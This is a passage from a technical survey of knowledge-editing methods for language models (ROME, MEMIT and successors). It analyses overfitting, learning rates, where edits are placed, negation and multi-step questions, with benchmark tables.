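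When Zhang and colleagues removed the output term, LTI performed about as badly as ordinary ROME, but it kept part of its advantage when they removed the subject term instead. Much of the improvement may therefore come from targeting a less extreme probability, with the subject's internal representation contributing less. The method also has no suitable behaviour to imitate if the model keeps giving the old answer when the new fact is stated in the prompt.

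### The same tests on newer models

GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B date from 2019 to 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, repeated the EVOKE tests on newer models. The table again gives the percentage of prompts on which the new object was more probable than the correct answer:

| | Two-step question | Same subject, different relation | Same relation, different subject | Different subject, after the new fact |
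|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 6.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ROME | 32.6 | 57.4 | 15.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 43.4 | 72.9 | 18.3 | 72.3 |
| Mistral-7B, unedited | 14.2 | 2.4 | 16.2 | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 40.5 | 50.9 | 19.4 | 37.0 |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 45.3 | 70.3 | 21.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, unedited | 5.5 | 6.3 | 13.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ROME | 30.2 | 67.3 | 18.4 | 43.0 |
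| Qwen3.5-9B, MEMIT | 28.6 | 75.3 | 18.6 | 45.7 |

Like GPT-J, the newer models make many errors about the edited subject and few about others. Their error rates after ROME edits are lower than GPT-J's, but their rates on prompts about the same subject were also much lower before editing. ROME raises the error rate on these prompts by 48 to 61 percentage points in the newer models, compared with 74 in GPT-J. These figures cover only direct completion, and the edited models often answer the same two-step questions correctly in an ordinary chat.

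Zhang and colleagues found less overfitting with MEMIT than with ROME in GPT-J, and spreading MEMIT's edits over more layers reduced overfitting further. In the newer models, MEMIT does worse than ROME on prompts about the same subject even though it still edits several layers, so the number of layers can't be the only thing that matters.

### A learning rate of 0.5

Ye and colleagues found that the learning rate used to compute the target vector has a surprisingly large influence. ROME and MEMIT use Adam, a common version of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.5, and most later methods have copied this value. Adam's first step changes each number in the vector by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the first step therefore has a length of about 0.5 × √4096 = 32, compared with 0.64 at a learning rate of 0.01.

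In the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT capped the change at 4 times the original vector's length, compared with 0.75 times in GPT-J. A change that reaches the Llama cap produces a vector at least three times as long as the original, even if the change points in exactly the opposite direction, so the cap is too loose to keep the result within the model's usual range.

Ye and colleagues found evidence of this overfitting when they compared the optimized vectors from 1,031 edits to Llama-3.1-8B with the unedited model's vectors for the same subjects. At a learning rate of 0.5, the optimized vectors tended to become extremely long without a cap on their length, and even with the cap they were well outside the normal range. Lowering the rate to 0.01 and allowing 100 steps instead of 25 made them similar to the unedited model's vectors.

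MEMIT with the lower rate also did better than MEMIT with LTI on edit success and all four overfitting tests, although it had none of LTI's additional constraints. The LTI version still used a rate of 0.5.

This weakens explanations that put the blame entirely on the method's design. Both versions of MEMIT use the same loss, edit the same layers at the same token, and calculate the weight change with the same formula. If lowering the learning rate removes much of the overfitting, the design can't have made it inevitable. But the loss is still part of the problem. It gives a good score to vectors that overfit and vectors that don't, and so leaves the choice between them to the optimizer. (Ye and colleagues develop this into a general argument about what an edit can determine.)

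The lower rate probably helps in part by keeping the search close to its starting point. Each number in the vector can move by roughly 1 in 100 steps of about 0.01, compared with about 12.5 in 25 steps of 0.5. A tighter cap at the old rate might have a similar effect, which would be easy to test.

Excess length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The GPT-J cap of 0.75 limits the new vector to 1.75 times the length of the original, yet after MEMIT edits the new object still outranked the correct answer on 82% of prompts about the same subject. A vector of fairly normal length can evidently overfit if its direction is unsuitable.

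The learning-rate comparison covers only one model and omits reworded prompts. The omission matters because LTI gained specificity partly by doing worse on those prompts, and a smaller change to the vector might have the same effect. Edits can also fail if the change is too small. Zhang and colleagues had to raise MEMIT's cap in GPT-2 XL from 0.75 to 1.25 because too many edits failed. Ye and colleagues did not combine LTI with the lower learning rate, so it is unclear whether LTI's extra terms would still be useful.

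### Reliance on the subject at the expense of the relation

*Causal Path Alignment* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examines how an edited model reaches the new answer. In the prompt for an edit that makes Lionel Messi a citizen of Germany, "Messi" provides the subject and "is a citizen of" provides the relation. After a good edit, the model should need both to answer "Germany".

The researchers first measured how strongly the loss responded to small changes in the hidden states above the edited layer. In both GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, the gradient averaged over 100 edits was large at the last token of the subject and the last token of the relation. In Qwen, it stayed large at both positions throughout the optimization. A change at either position could therefore have made the new answer more likely.

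They then ran causal tracing on the models before and after editing. For each MLP output m, they compared its effect on the new object o* in the edited model with its effect on the old object o in the original model:

RIE(m) = log [IE_edited(o*, m) / IE_original(o, m)]

IE, the indirect effect, is the increase in the object's probability when the researchers restore m in a corrupted run. The ratio rose sharply at the subject's last token and much less at the relation's. When they edited the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect at the subject increased from about 0.2 to 0.8, while the relation's contribution hardly grew. Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimizer takes a shortcut, in which the subject almost determines the answer by itself:

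P(o* | s, r) ≈ P(o* | s)

Some of this increase would occur even without a shortcut. The optimizer can only change the vector at the subject, so even an edit that used the relation properly would increase this vector's effect. A successful edit also brings the new answer's probability close to 100%, whereas GPT-2 XL gave correct answers an average probability of 27% in the original ROME study. The subject's effect could more than triple for this reason alone. The contrast between subject and relation is therefore more informative than the size of the rise at the subject.

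EVOKE tests the shortcut more directly, by changing the relation and checking whether the new object still appears. In GPT-J edited with ROME, the new object's average probability on such prompts rose from 0.6% before editing to 54% after. This is clearly too high, but far below the near-certainty on the edit prompt, so the relation still has some influence.

To strengthen that influence, Causal Path Alignment (CPA) splits the optimization in two. It first adjusts the hidden state at the relation's last token, in a layer above the edit, until the model gives the new answer. Call the result h_r*. It then looks for a value v at the subject that makes the model produce this state by itself:

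minimize ‖F(v, p) − h_r*‖

where F(v, p) is the state that the model computes at the relation's last token when v is in place. In GPT-J, the edit is at layer 6 and the relation state at layer 11. Like LTI's subject term, the second step requires the model to match a whole vector instead of one answer's probability.

The table compares CPA with ordinary ROME and LTI. "Other facts kept" is the relation specificity score, which measures whether the new object stays out of other facts about the subject. The probabilities come from EVOKE, and all figures are in per cent:

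| | Other facts kept | Probability of new object | Probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 52.8 | 53.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-J, LTI | 82.5 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-J, CPA | 83.5 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 70.7 | 16.6 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LTI | 84.6 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CPA | 92.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 56.9 | 18.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, LTI | 78.1 | 16.4 | 11.6 |
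| Qwen2.5-14B, CPA | 84.5 | 6.9 | 12.7 |

CPA is clearly better than ROME at keeping the new object out of the subject's other facts. Its advantage over LTI is small in GPT-J and larger in the Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-7B, CPA almost eliminates the new object, but the correct answer is slightly less probable than with ROME, so here too, suppressing the wrong answer isn't enough to restore the correct one.

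CPA works less well when the edit prompt is a question. On ZsRE, its efficacy in GPT-J was 87.1% and its paraphrase success 71.0%, compared with 99.9% and 94.2% for ROME. Using a later layer for the relation state generally protected other facts better but made the edit less successful on rewordings. Tying an edit more closely to its relation can also make it more dependent on the particular words that express the relation.

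All these CPA and LTI results use a learning rate of 0.5. The optimizer may favour the subject partly because this rate makes its first steps large. Repeating the tracing with a rate of 0.01 would show how much of the shortcut remains. It is also unclear whether the edit should be made at the subject's last token at all.

### Target vectors that the new weights do not reproduce

A good target value can still be lost when MEMIT writes it into the weights, because the update is a compromise between many edits and the old facts. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, compared the model's predictions with the optimized vector inserted directly and its predictions after the weight update. For a batch of m edits, they calculated

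p = (1/m) Σᵢ 1/P(oᵢ*)

in both cases and took the difference. A gap near zero means that the new weights do about as well as the optimized vectors. If the gap was more than 1, the researchers optimized new vectors for the edited model and updated the weights again.

They tested this on batches of 1,000 CounterFact edits and counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the model's top prediction. The results for MEMIT were:

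| | Gap | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one round | 11,360 | 79.0 | 22.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, four rounds | 0.47 | 99.7 | 35.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-J, one round | 1.22 | 99.0 | 75.0 | 69.3 |
| GPT-J, two rounds | 0.03 | 99.3 | 80.7 | 66.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, one round | 199 | 91.7 | 70.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, two rounds | 4,664 | 14.3 | 9.7 | 6.7 |

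In GPT-2 XL, a single update often failed to reproduce the target vector, but repeating it almost eliminated failures on the edit prompt. A few edits could account for the large initial gap. In a batch of 1,000, eleven edits that leave the new object with a probability of one in a million would raise the average inverse probability by 11,000.

GPT-J had little room for improvement because its first update was already accurate. The second round of MEMIT ruined Llama-2-7B, raising its perplexity on ordinary text from 42 to more than 9,000. The same model did not collapse under repeated editing with PMET, a related method, so the collapse depends on the method as well as the model.

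After four rounds, the edits in GPT-2 XL worked on almost every edit prompt but on only 36% of paraphrases. By then, the new weights reproduced the effect of the target vectors very well on the edit prompts, so most of the remaining failures must have another cause. Either the target vector suits only the original wording, or the key changes when other text precedes the subject.

### Partly revealed answers in diffusion models

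Masked diffusion language models provide a clearer case of a target value that fails outside the conditions it was optimized under. These models start with a row of mask tokens in place of the answer and fill in one or more at each step, not necessarily from left to right, using the text on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) adapted MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared them with ordinary models of similar size. In all of them, causal tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token.

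The adapted method optimizes the target value with the entire answer masked. To change Messi's team to "Inter Miami", for example, it optimizes the value so that the model predicts both words from two masks. But the model may fill in "Inter" first and then have to predict "Miami" with "Inter" visible, a case the optimization didn't include. An ordinary left-to-right model doesn't have this problem because its loss already includes predicting "Miami" after "Inter".

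Park and Jo tested answers of one to four tokens, with 200 facts for each length. The table shows the percentage of successful edits. "Corrected" refers to a version that also optimizes the target value with parts of the answer visible:

| Tokens in the answer | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
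| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

CounterFact would hardly have revealed the problem, since about 98% of its new objects are a single token in LLaDA.

To check the cause, the researchers selected LLaDA edits after which the model predicted every token correctly while the whole answer was masked. They then revealed the correct first token. The model got the second token wrong in 33% of cases with two-token answers, and at least one of the remaining tokens wrong in 53% of cases with four-token answers. Because the revealed token was correct, these failures can't be due to an earlier mistake by the model.

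The correction changes only the optimization, leaving the edited layers and the weight-update formula the same. At each step after the first, it reveals a random selection of the answer's tokens and adjusts the vector so that the model predicts the others. Success on four-token answers in LLaDA rose from 27% to 73%, which is strong evidence that the missing conditions caused most of the failures.

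Varying these conditions also helped. With three-token answers in LLaDA, revealing random positions raised the success rate 14.5 percentage points above that of the next-best policy. The corrected edits also worked when the model filled in the answer in a different order or several tokens at a time. Reworded prompts remained harder, and success on four-token answers rose only from 14% to 36%. The correction varies how much of the answer is visible, but the optimization still uses only one wording of the request.

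## Edits tied to the last token of the subject's name

ROME and MEMIT take the key from the last token of the subject's name and insert the target value there too. For the Space Needle, that token is "Needle". Meng and colleagues chose this position based on causal tracing. In a left-to-right model, it is also the first position whose vector can represent the whole name. The vector at "Space" contains no information about the next word, so an update there would apply equally to the Space Shuttle.

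Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the words after the subject's name can't affect the key. In most prompts, the relation comes after the name. "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" therefore receive the same share of the planned change, although completing them requires different facts. Only the layers above the edit can distinguish between the two prompts.

### Causal tracing with noise on the relation

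Causal tracing as Meng and colleagues used it adds noise to the subject's tokens, so it can only show where the model uses information about the subject. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) added the noise to the relation's tokens instead. In GPT-2 XL, restoring one layer's output at the relation's last token raised the probability of the right answer by 2.23 percentage points on average, compared with 0.04 at the subject's last token. The figures were 3.15 and 0.04 in GPT-J, but 0.06 and 0.01 in Llama-2-7B.

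Part of this contrast comes from the test's design. When the relation follows the name, noise on the relation can't reach the name's vectors, so restoring them has no effect. The relation's last token is also the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Each version of tracing is therefore biased towards the positions where the corrupted information ends up, and neither establishes the best place for an edit.

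*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a method without noise, which approximates the MLP layers with sparse features and estimates from gradients which features contributed to an answer. For 1,000 CounterFact prompts in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, about half of the important features were at the prompt's last token, and more than 75% were at either that token or the subject's last token. This is a count of features and doesn't measure their combined effect, but it suggests that an edit at the subject leaves much of the computation untouched.

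### One edited fact in three kinds of prompt

Suppose an edit has moved the Space Needle to Paris. A new prompt may contain the name before the relation, leave the name out, or put the relation first. The mechanism makes a different prediction for each:

| Prompt | Key at the edited layer | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is located in | Close to the edit key | "Paris" |
| The Space Needle was designed by | The same key | "Paris" or something French may intrude |
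| The tower built for Seattle's 1962 World's Fair is located in | No key at "Needle" | The old answer |
| The Space Needle opened in 1962. It is located in | Close to the edit key at "Needle", a different key at "It" | "Paris", if later attention goes back to "Needle" |
| The city that is home to the Space Needle is | Shifted by the words before the name | Usually "Paris" |

When the name comes first, ROME does well on rewordings and badly on the subject's other facts, as predicted. *Relation Also Knows* adds a test of those other facts to CounterFact. It uses only prompts the unedited model already answers, so unedited models score 100%. After ROME edits, the original answer remained more probable than the new object on only 41.1% of these prompts in GPT-2 XL, 48.5% in GPT-J and 53.6% in Llama-2-7B. After an edit changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL named his club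 as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. The model still answered with a football club, so the relation had some influence, but the new vector had linked Messi to China in general.

In December 2022, Jacques Thibodeau posted an investigation of ROME on the forum LessWrong. In a few hand-written examples, the edited model did not apply the new fact when the prompt described the subject without naming it. An edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome also failed when the prompt began with Rome and asked for the tower.

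A benchmark called BAKE tests this opposite direction on a larger scale. If an edit makes Paris the capital of England, the reverse question gives "England" and checks whether "Paris" is now more probable than "London". Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, collected the published results for left-to-right models, in per cent:

| | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Reverse question |
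|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 98.0 | 94.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.2 | 87.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 99.7 | 94.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 99.9 | 96.9 | 0.1 |

These failures are as complete as the mechanism predicts, but the missing key may not be their only cause. Even unedited language models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. A reverse question also requires the model to produce the subject's name, which a description like the one in the table does not.

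BAKE also has yes-or-no questions that contain both names, such as whether the capital of England is Paris. ROME's success rate on them was 33.9% in GPT-J and 40.8% in Llama-2-7B. The presence of the subject's name could explain the improvement, but nobody measured how often these two models say yes without the edit. Guo and colleagues measured this for two other models, which said yes to 30.6% and 18.2% of the questions before editing.

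When the relation comes first, the key at "Needle" can include information about it. An edit could in principle use this to distinguish the tower's city from its architect, but ROME averages the key over unrelated prefixes, which discards most of the distinction. The relation also shifts the key only moderately. In Dong and colleagues' edits about John Smith, changing a relation placed before the name moved the key about 40% as far as changing the person did. Some of CounterFact's rewordings, including one about Gazi University, move the relation to the other side of the name. ROME still scores high on paraphrases, so the order usually seems to make little difference, at least when the test only compares two probabilities.

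### Moving the edit to the end of the prompt

The last token of the prompt can draw on both the subject and the relation, which makes it an obvious alternative. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Is Editable*, compared the two positions on KEBench, a set of factual questions with rewordings. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
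| ROME, subject's last token | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| ROME, question's last token | 44.1 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT, subject's last token | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| MEMIT, question's last token | 37.6 | 27.1 |

When the question's wording changes, ROME keeps 88% of its accuracy if the edit is made at the subject, but only 54% if it is made at the end of the question. This is expected because new wording after the name changes the key at the end of the question but not the key at the subject.

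The drop on the original questions needs another explanation, because ROME's formula returns the target value for its own edit key whichever token position the key comes from. The choice of layer is a likely cause. ROME and MEMIT normally edit early or middle layers, but Geva and colleagues found that the last position receives most of its information about the subject in later layers. At the layer usually edited, the key at the end of a question may therefore contain little information about the subject.

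Deng and colleagues regard the dependence on the subject as a weakness because a long passage may have no single subject to locate. Their method, UnKE, also edits at the last token of the question, but it trains all the weights of one transformer layer, including attention, and penalizes changes to the vectors at earlier tokens. Editing at the end of a prompt is evidently possible, but ROME's procedure doesn't work there without changes.

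Repeated edits create a further problem. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is" or "in", while their subjects differ. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, made CounterFact edits one after another at either position. They also tested a version that protects earlier edits by adding their keys to the key covariance, so that new updates change those keys' outputs less. These are the success rates on the edit prompts, in per cent:

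| | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 edits, end of prompt | 22.4 | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| 300 edits, end of prompt, protected | 50.8 | 65.4 | 54.7 |
| 300 edits, subject | 82.4 | 96.0 | 79.7 |
| 300 edits, subject, protected | 98.0 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| 2,000 edits, end of prompt, protected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 edits, subject, protected | 97.1 | 98.0 | 95.6 |

The effect of overlapping keys on such a sequence can be roughly estimated. Suppose every later edit adds a fraction w of its planned change at an earlier edit's key. If all planned changes have the same length and unrelated directions, the unwanted change after n more edits is about w√n times as long as a single planned change. After 300 more edits, this ratio is about 0.5 for w = 0.03 and 3.5 for w = 0.2. Protecting the earlier keys can't fully solve the problem when the keys overlap, because protecting an old edit at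 "is" also weakens the next edit at "is".

The overlap extends to ordinary text, which is full of such words. After 300 protected edits, Llama-3-8B scored 49.5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with edits at the end of the prompt, and 60.1 with edits at the subject. By 2,000 edits, the model edited at the end of the prompt had collapsed. (Without protection, so had the one edited at the subject.)

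### Editing at the relation's last token

*Relation Also Knows* moves the edit to the relation's last token and also changes the layer. Its method, RETS, edits layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, layer 18 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 23 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. By these layers, the relation's last token has received information about the subject. In a trial with 50 prompts, results at this token fluctuated in the earlier layers and stabilized only in the middle-to-late layers.

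The difficulty at this position is that "Messi is a native speaker of" and "Ronaldo is a native speaker of" have similar keys. RETS therefore collects keys K_p from the same position in prompts about other subjects and adds them to the covariance:

Ŵ = W + Λ[(C + K_pK_pᵀ)⁻¹k*]ᵀ

For example, suppose the first component of a key represents the relation and the second the subject, with k* = (3, 1) for Messi and k = (3, −1) for Ronaldo. If C is the identity matrix, the retrieval weight for Ronaldo is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Adding Ronaldo's key to C lowers his weight to 8/46, or 0.17, and leaves Messi's at 1. The update now depends mainly on the subject component, where the two keys differ.

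The table compares RETS with ROME on single CounterFact edits, in per cent. "Unconstrained" means RETS without the added keys:

| | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Other subjects unchanged | Subject's other facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS unconstrained | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
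| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-J, RETS unconstrained | 100.0 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 99.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, RETS | 98.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

RETS preserves the subject's other facts much better, but it scores 19 to 25 points lower on rewordings and 5 to 14 points lower on other subjects. The average of the four scores hardly changes. Without the added keys, the edit spreads to most other subjects, just as a ROME edit spreads to the subject's other facts.

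Perfect efficacy at the relation's last token also means the position alone can't explain Deng and colleagues' low scores on original questions. The later layer probably helps, although the two studies use different questions and scoring.

RETS has another drawback when the model writes freely about the subject. On CounterFact's vocabulary test, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's score from 34.7 to 42.0, while RETS lowered it slightly, to 32.6. In GPT-J, the score was 29.7 without any edit and 29.2 with RETS. The model gives the new answer when a prompt ends in a suitable way, but the rest of what it writes about the subject shows no sign of the new fact. RETS also made the text more repetitive. The unconstrained version did not, so the added keys seem to cause the repetition.

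### "Is" and "is not"

A prompt can be negated by changing only the words after the name. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" have the same key at "Darrieux", so an edit that changes the actress's language from French to English produces the same vector there in both prompts.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested what models do with it. They computed edits on either the plain or the negated sentence and then tested both. The methods were MEMIT, PMET, EMMET, RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit, AlphaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT with LTI, the remedy for overfitting described earlier. ROME was not included, but EMMET is a close relative, and all nine methods edit at the subject's last token. Each made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. For MEMIT in Llama-3-8B, the model produced exactly the new object in the following percentages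 of cases:

| Edit sentence and test prompt | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | WikiCounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is", then "is" | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| "is", then "is not" | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
| "is not", then "is not" | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| "is not", then "is" | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

In the last row, an edit computed to make the model say that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English usually makes it say that her mother tongue *is* English. The optimizer only had to make "English" likely. The key is the same in both sentences, so the resulting vector has the same effect in each.

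The paper's results are more mixed than its conclusions that the words between the subject and the answer have little influence and that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On CounterFact, adding "not" lowered MEMIT's rate by 29 points, so the later layers make some use of the word. On WikiCounterFact, the nine methods gave the new object after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time in Llama-3-8B. After MEMIT edits, the new object was still more probable than the old one ("English" over "French", for example) on 80% of these negated prompts, but the model usually began with some other word.

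The researchers did not report how unedited models complete the negated prompts. If the original model continues "is not" with "French", then the edited model's answer of "English" partly reflects a weakness with negation that existed before the edit. This objection applies less to the "is not, then is" results, because an unedited model is unlikely to give English as Darrieux's mother tongue.

A second test in the same paper asked the models to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true. On CounterFact, MEMIT's accuracy dropped from 98.2% for completing the edit prompt to 64.6% on this test in Llama-3-8B, and from 93.4% to 37.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. The statement contains the subject's name, so the edit should be active, but the correct answer is "True", a word the optimization never made more likely.

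### Attention in both directions

Edits may depend on the last token of the subject's name only because earlier positions lack information from later tokens, or because models look up facts at that last token. Masked diffusion models can distinguish these explanations, since every position can attend to the whole prompt. The dependence should disappear if the first explanation is right and remain if the second is.

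Guo and colleagues first checked whether the subject's vectors in LLaDA contain information about the relation. They restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in the first layer. The layer kept 84% of its effect on the answer when these tokens could attend only to the relation, but 21% when they could attend only to one another. The first attention layer and the next eight MLP layers together restored 94% of the probability lost when the subject was masked. So in LLaDA, the key at the subject depends on the relation in the prompt.

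They then compared three versions of their editing method, which wrote the update at the name's first token, at an average over the name or at its last token. On 1,000 BAKE edits that they had not used to choose the position, the success rates in per cent were:

| | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Reverse question | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 97.5 | 67.6 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
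| Average over the name | 97.9 | 75.4 | 58.6 | 55.9 |
| Last token | 98.2 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 57.8 |

(The reverse scores are high because this method installs a separate edit for the reverse direction.)

Every position in the name is usable, but the last is best on all four measures. On paraphrases, it scores 6.7 points higher than the average over the name and 14.5 points higher than the first token. Park and Jo found a similar result with MEMIT in LLaDA and Dream. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, were still strong at its first, and were much weaker at the first token after the name.

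Causal attention explains part of why edits depend on the last token of the subject's name. It makes the first token a poor place for an edit in a left-to-right model, and removing the restriction makes that token usable. But it can't explain why edits fail just after the name in a diffusion model, where that position can attend to everything the name's tokens can. The model apparently looks up the fact at the name's tokens.

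Dream might have inherited this pattern, since its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so inheritance can't explain the pattern there. It is less clear why the last token stays ahead of the others on paraphrases. Guo and colleagues suggest that later tokens in a name gather more of the surrounding context, but they did not test this separately.

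Edits at the subject's name also have little effect on prompts that omit it. After an ordinary edit of this kind, LLaDA answered 22.5% of BAKE's reverse questions correctly, compared with 22.4% before, and Dream answered 20.1%, compared with 20.3%. Guo and colleagues also measured the retrieval weight in LLaDA, taking the highest value at any position in the prompt. It averaged 0.08 on reverse questions, hardly more than the 0.03 on prompts about other subjects. Adding a second edit, with its key at the new object, raised the weight on reverse questions to 0.56 and the success rate to 42.0%. Bidirectional attention therefore doesn't make an edit available without the subject's name, and each name that a question might start from needs its own key.

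Edits are also more sensitive to rewording when the key includes the relation, because even a change after the subject's name can alter the retrieval weight. In LLaDA, the average retrieval weight on paraphrases was about 0.6, and a standard edit succeeded on 96.9% of CounterFact's edit prompts but only 53.7% of its paraphrases. Hiding parts of the relation while computing the edit raised paraphrase success to 67.9% in LLaDA, and from 72.1% to 99.2% in Dream. It barely changed LLaDA's retrieval weight on BAKE's paraphrases, so LLaDA's improvement probably came from a target value that suits more wordings.

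A relation-dependent key might keep an edit from changing the subject's other facts, as RETS does. Whether LLaDA gains this advantage is unknown, because Guo and colleagues tested other subjects and unrelated text but not other facts about the same subject.

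## Two-step questions that recall the fact in later layers

Edits made at a subject's name have little effect on prompts that omit the name, as some two-step questions do. Suppose an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" doesn't mention Spain, so the model must first infer from "Barcelona" that the country is Spain, which researchers call the bridge entity, and then recall that Spain's capital is now Hartford.

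The edited fact can also come first in the chain. "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is" names Spain, so the key there should be close to the edit key, and the model then only has to recall Hartford's mayor, which it already knew. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives both examples and uses the MQuAKE benchmark, whose questions take two to four steps and depend on at least one edited fact. In *MQuAKE* (2023), most methods changed the separate facts in GPT-J almost perfectly, but the edited models did much worse on multi-step questions than the unedited one. Writing out the steps helped.

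### Where unedited models look up the two facts

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how unedited models process prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied internal vectors into another prompt, designed to make the model describe an entity, and checked whether the model named John Lennon (the bridge entity) or Yoko Ono (the answer).

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. On questions it answered correctly, Lennon first became readable at "Imagine" around layer 9 on average, and at the last token of the prompt around layer 15. Yoko Ono became readable at the last token around layer 16. These averages cover only the cases in which the method found the entity, and it found Lennon at "Imagine" 56% of the time. In 86% of cases, at least one of three tests detected information passing from "Imagine" to the last token, typically in the middle layers.

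This order explains why an edit can be at too early a layer. ROME edits layer 5 in Llama-2-7B, where the vector at "Barcelona" usually does not yet represent Spain. By the time it does, it has passed the edited matrix, so any further facts about Spain have to come from higher layers, which the edit did not change.

The bridge entity also affects the answer. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) replaced its representation at the last token with another entity's, such as China's instead of France's in a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The answer changed to match the new entity in 85% of cases in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

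### The second lookup in GPT-J

Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token of two-step prompts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The bridge entity was most prominent in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the subject, they saw no such peak for it before the answer emerged. (They scaled each curve to its own range, so the peaks show where the information is greatest, but not how strong it is.)

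They then tested whether the answer depends on the bridge entity. Let h be the vector at the last token and U the matrix that turns it into a score for every word. They lowered the bridge entity's scores to the minimum, called the resulting list s*, and looked for the change Δ that comes closest to producing it:

minimize ‖U(h + Δ) − s*‖²

Adding Δ in layers 17 to 19 clearly reduced the final probability of the answer. Doing the same with an unrelated word had no significant effect in any layer.

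A similar experiment on the MLP outputs pointed to layers 17 to 21, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that deep MLP layers retrieve the second fact. This evidence is weaker because the test, as the paper defines it, alters an MLP layer's output and then reads the answer from that same output. By then the layer has finished its lookup, so the test can't show that the layer used "Spain" to find "Madrid". A test that changed the layer's input would show whether it did.

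In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) propose a similar account at the level of single neurons, in which neurons linked to the bridge entity activate later neurons that hold the answer. Their method edits both groups. Its performance fell by 40% when it skipped the layers with the answer neurons, and by 17% when it skipped the layers with the bridge neurons.

### Editing the first fact or the second

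If the second lookup happens above the edited layers, it should matter a great deal which of the two facts an edit changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET, the MEMIT variant, in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. They used about 300 two-step cases of each kind. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the unedited model scored on the old answers and the edited model on the new ones:

| | First fact edited | Second fact edited |
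|---|---|---|
| Questions, unedited | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| Questions, PMET | 64.3 | 2.9 |
| Sentences to complete, unedited | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Sentences to complete, PMET | 43.4 | 4.6 |

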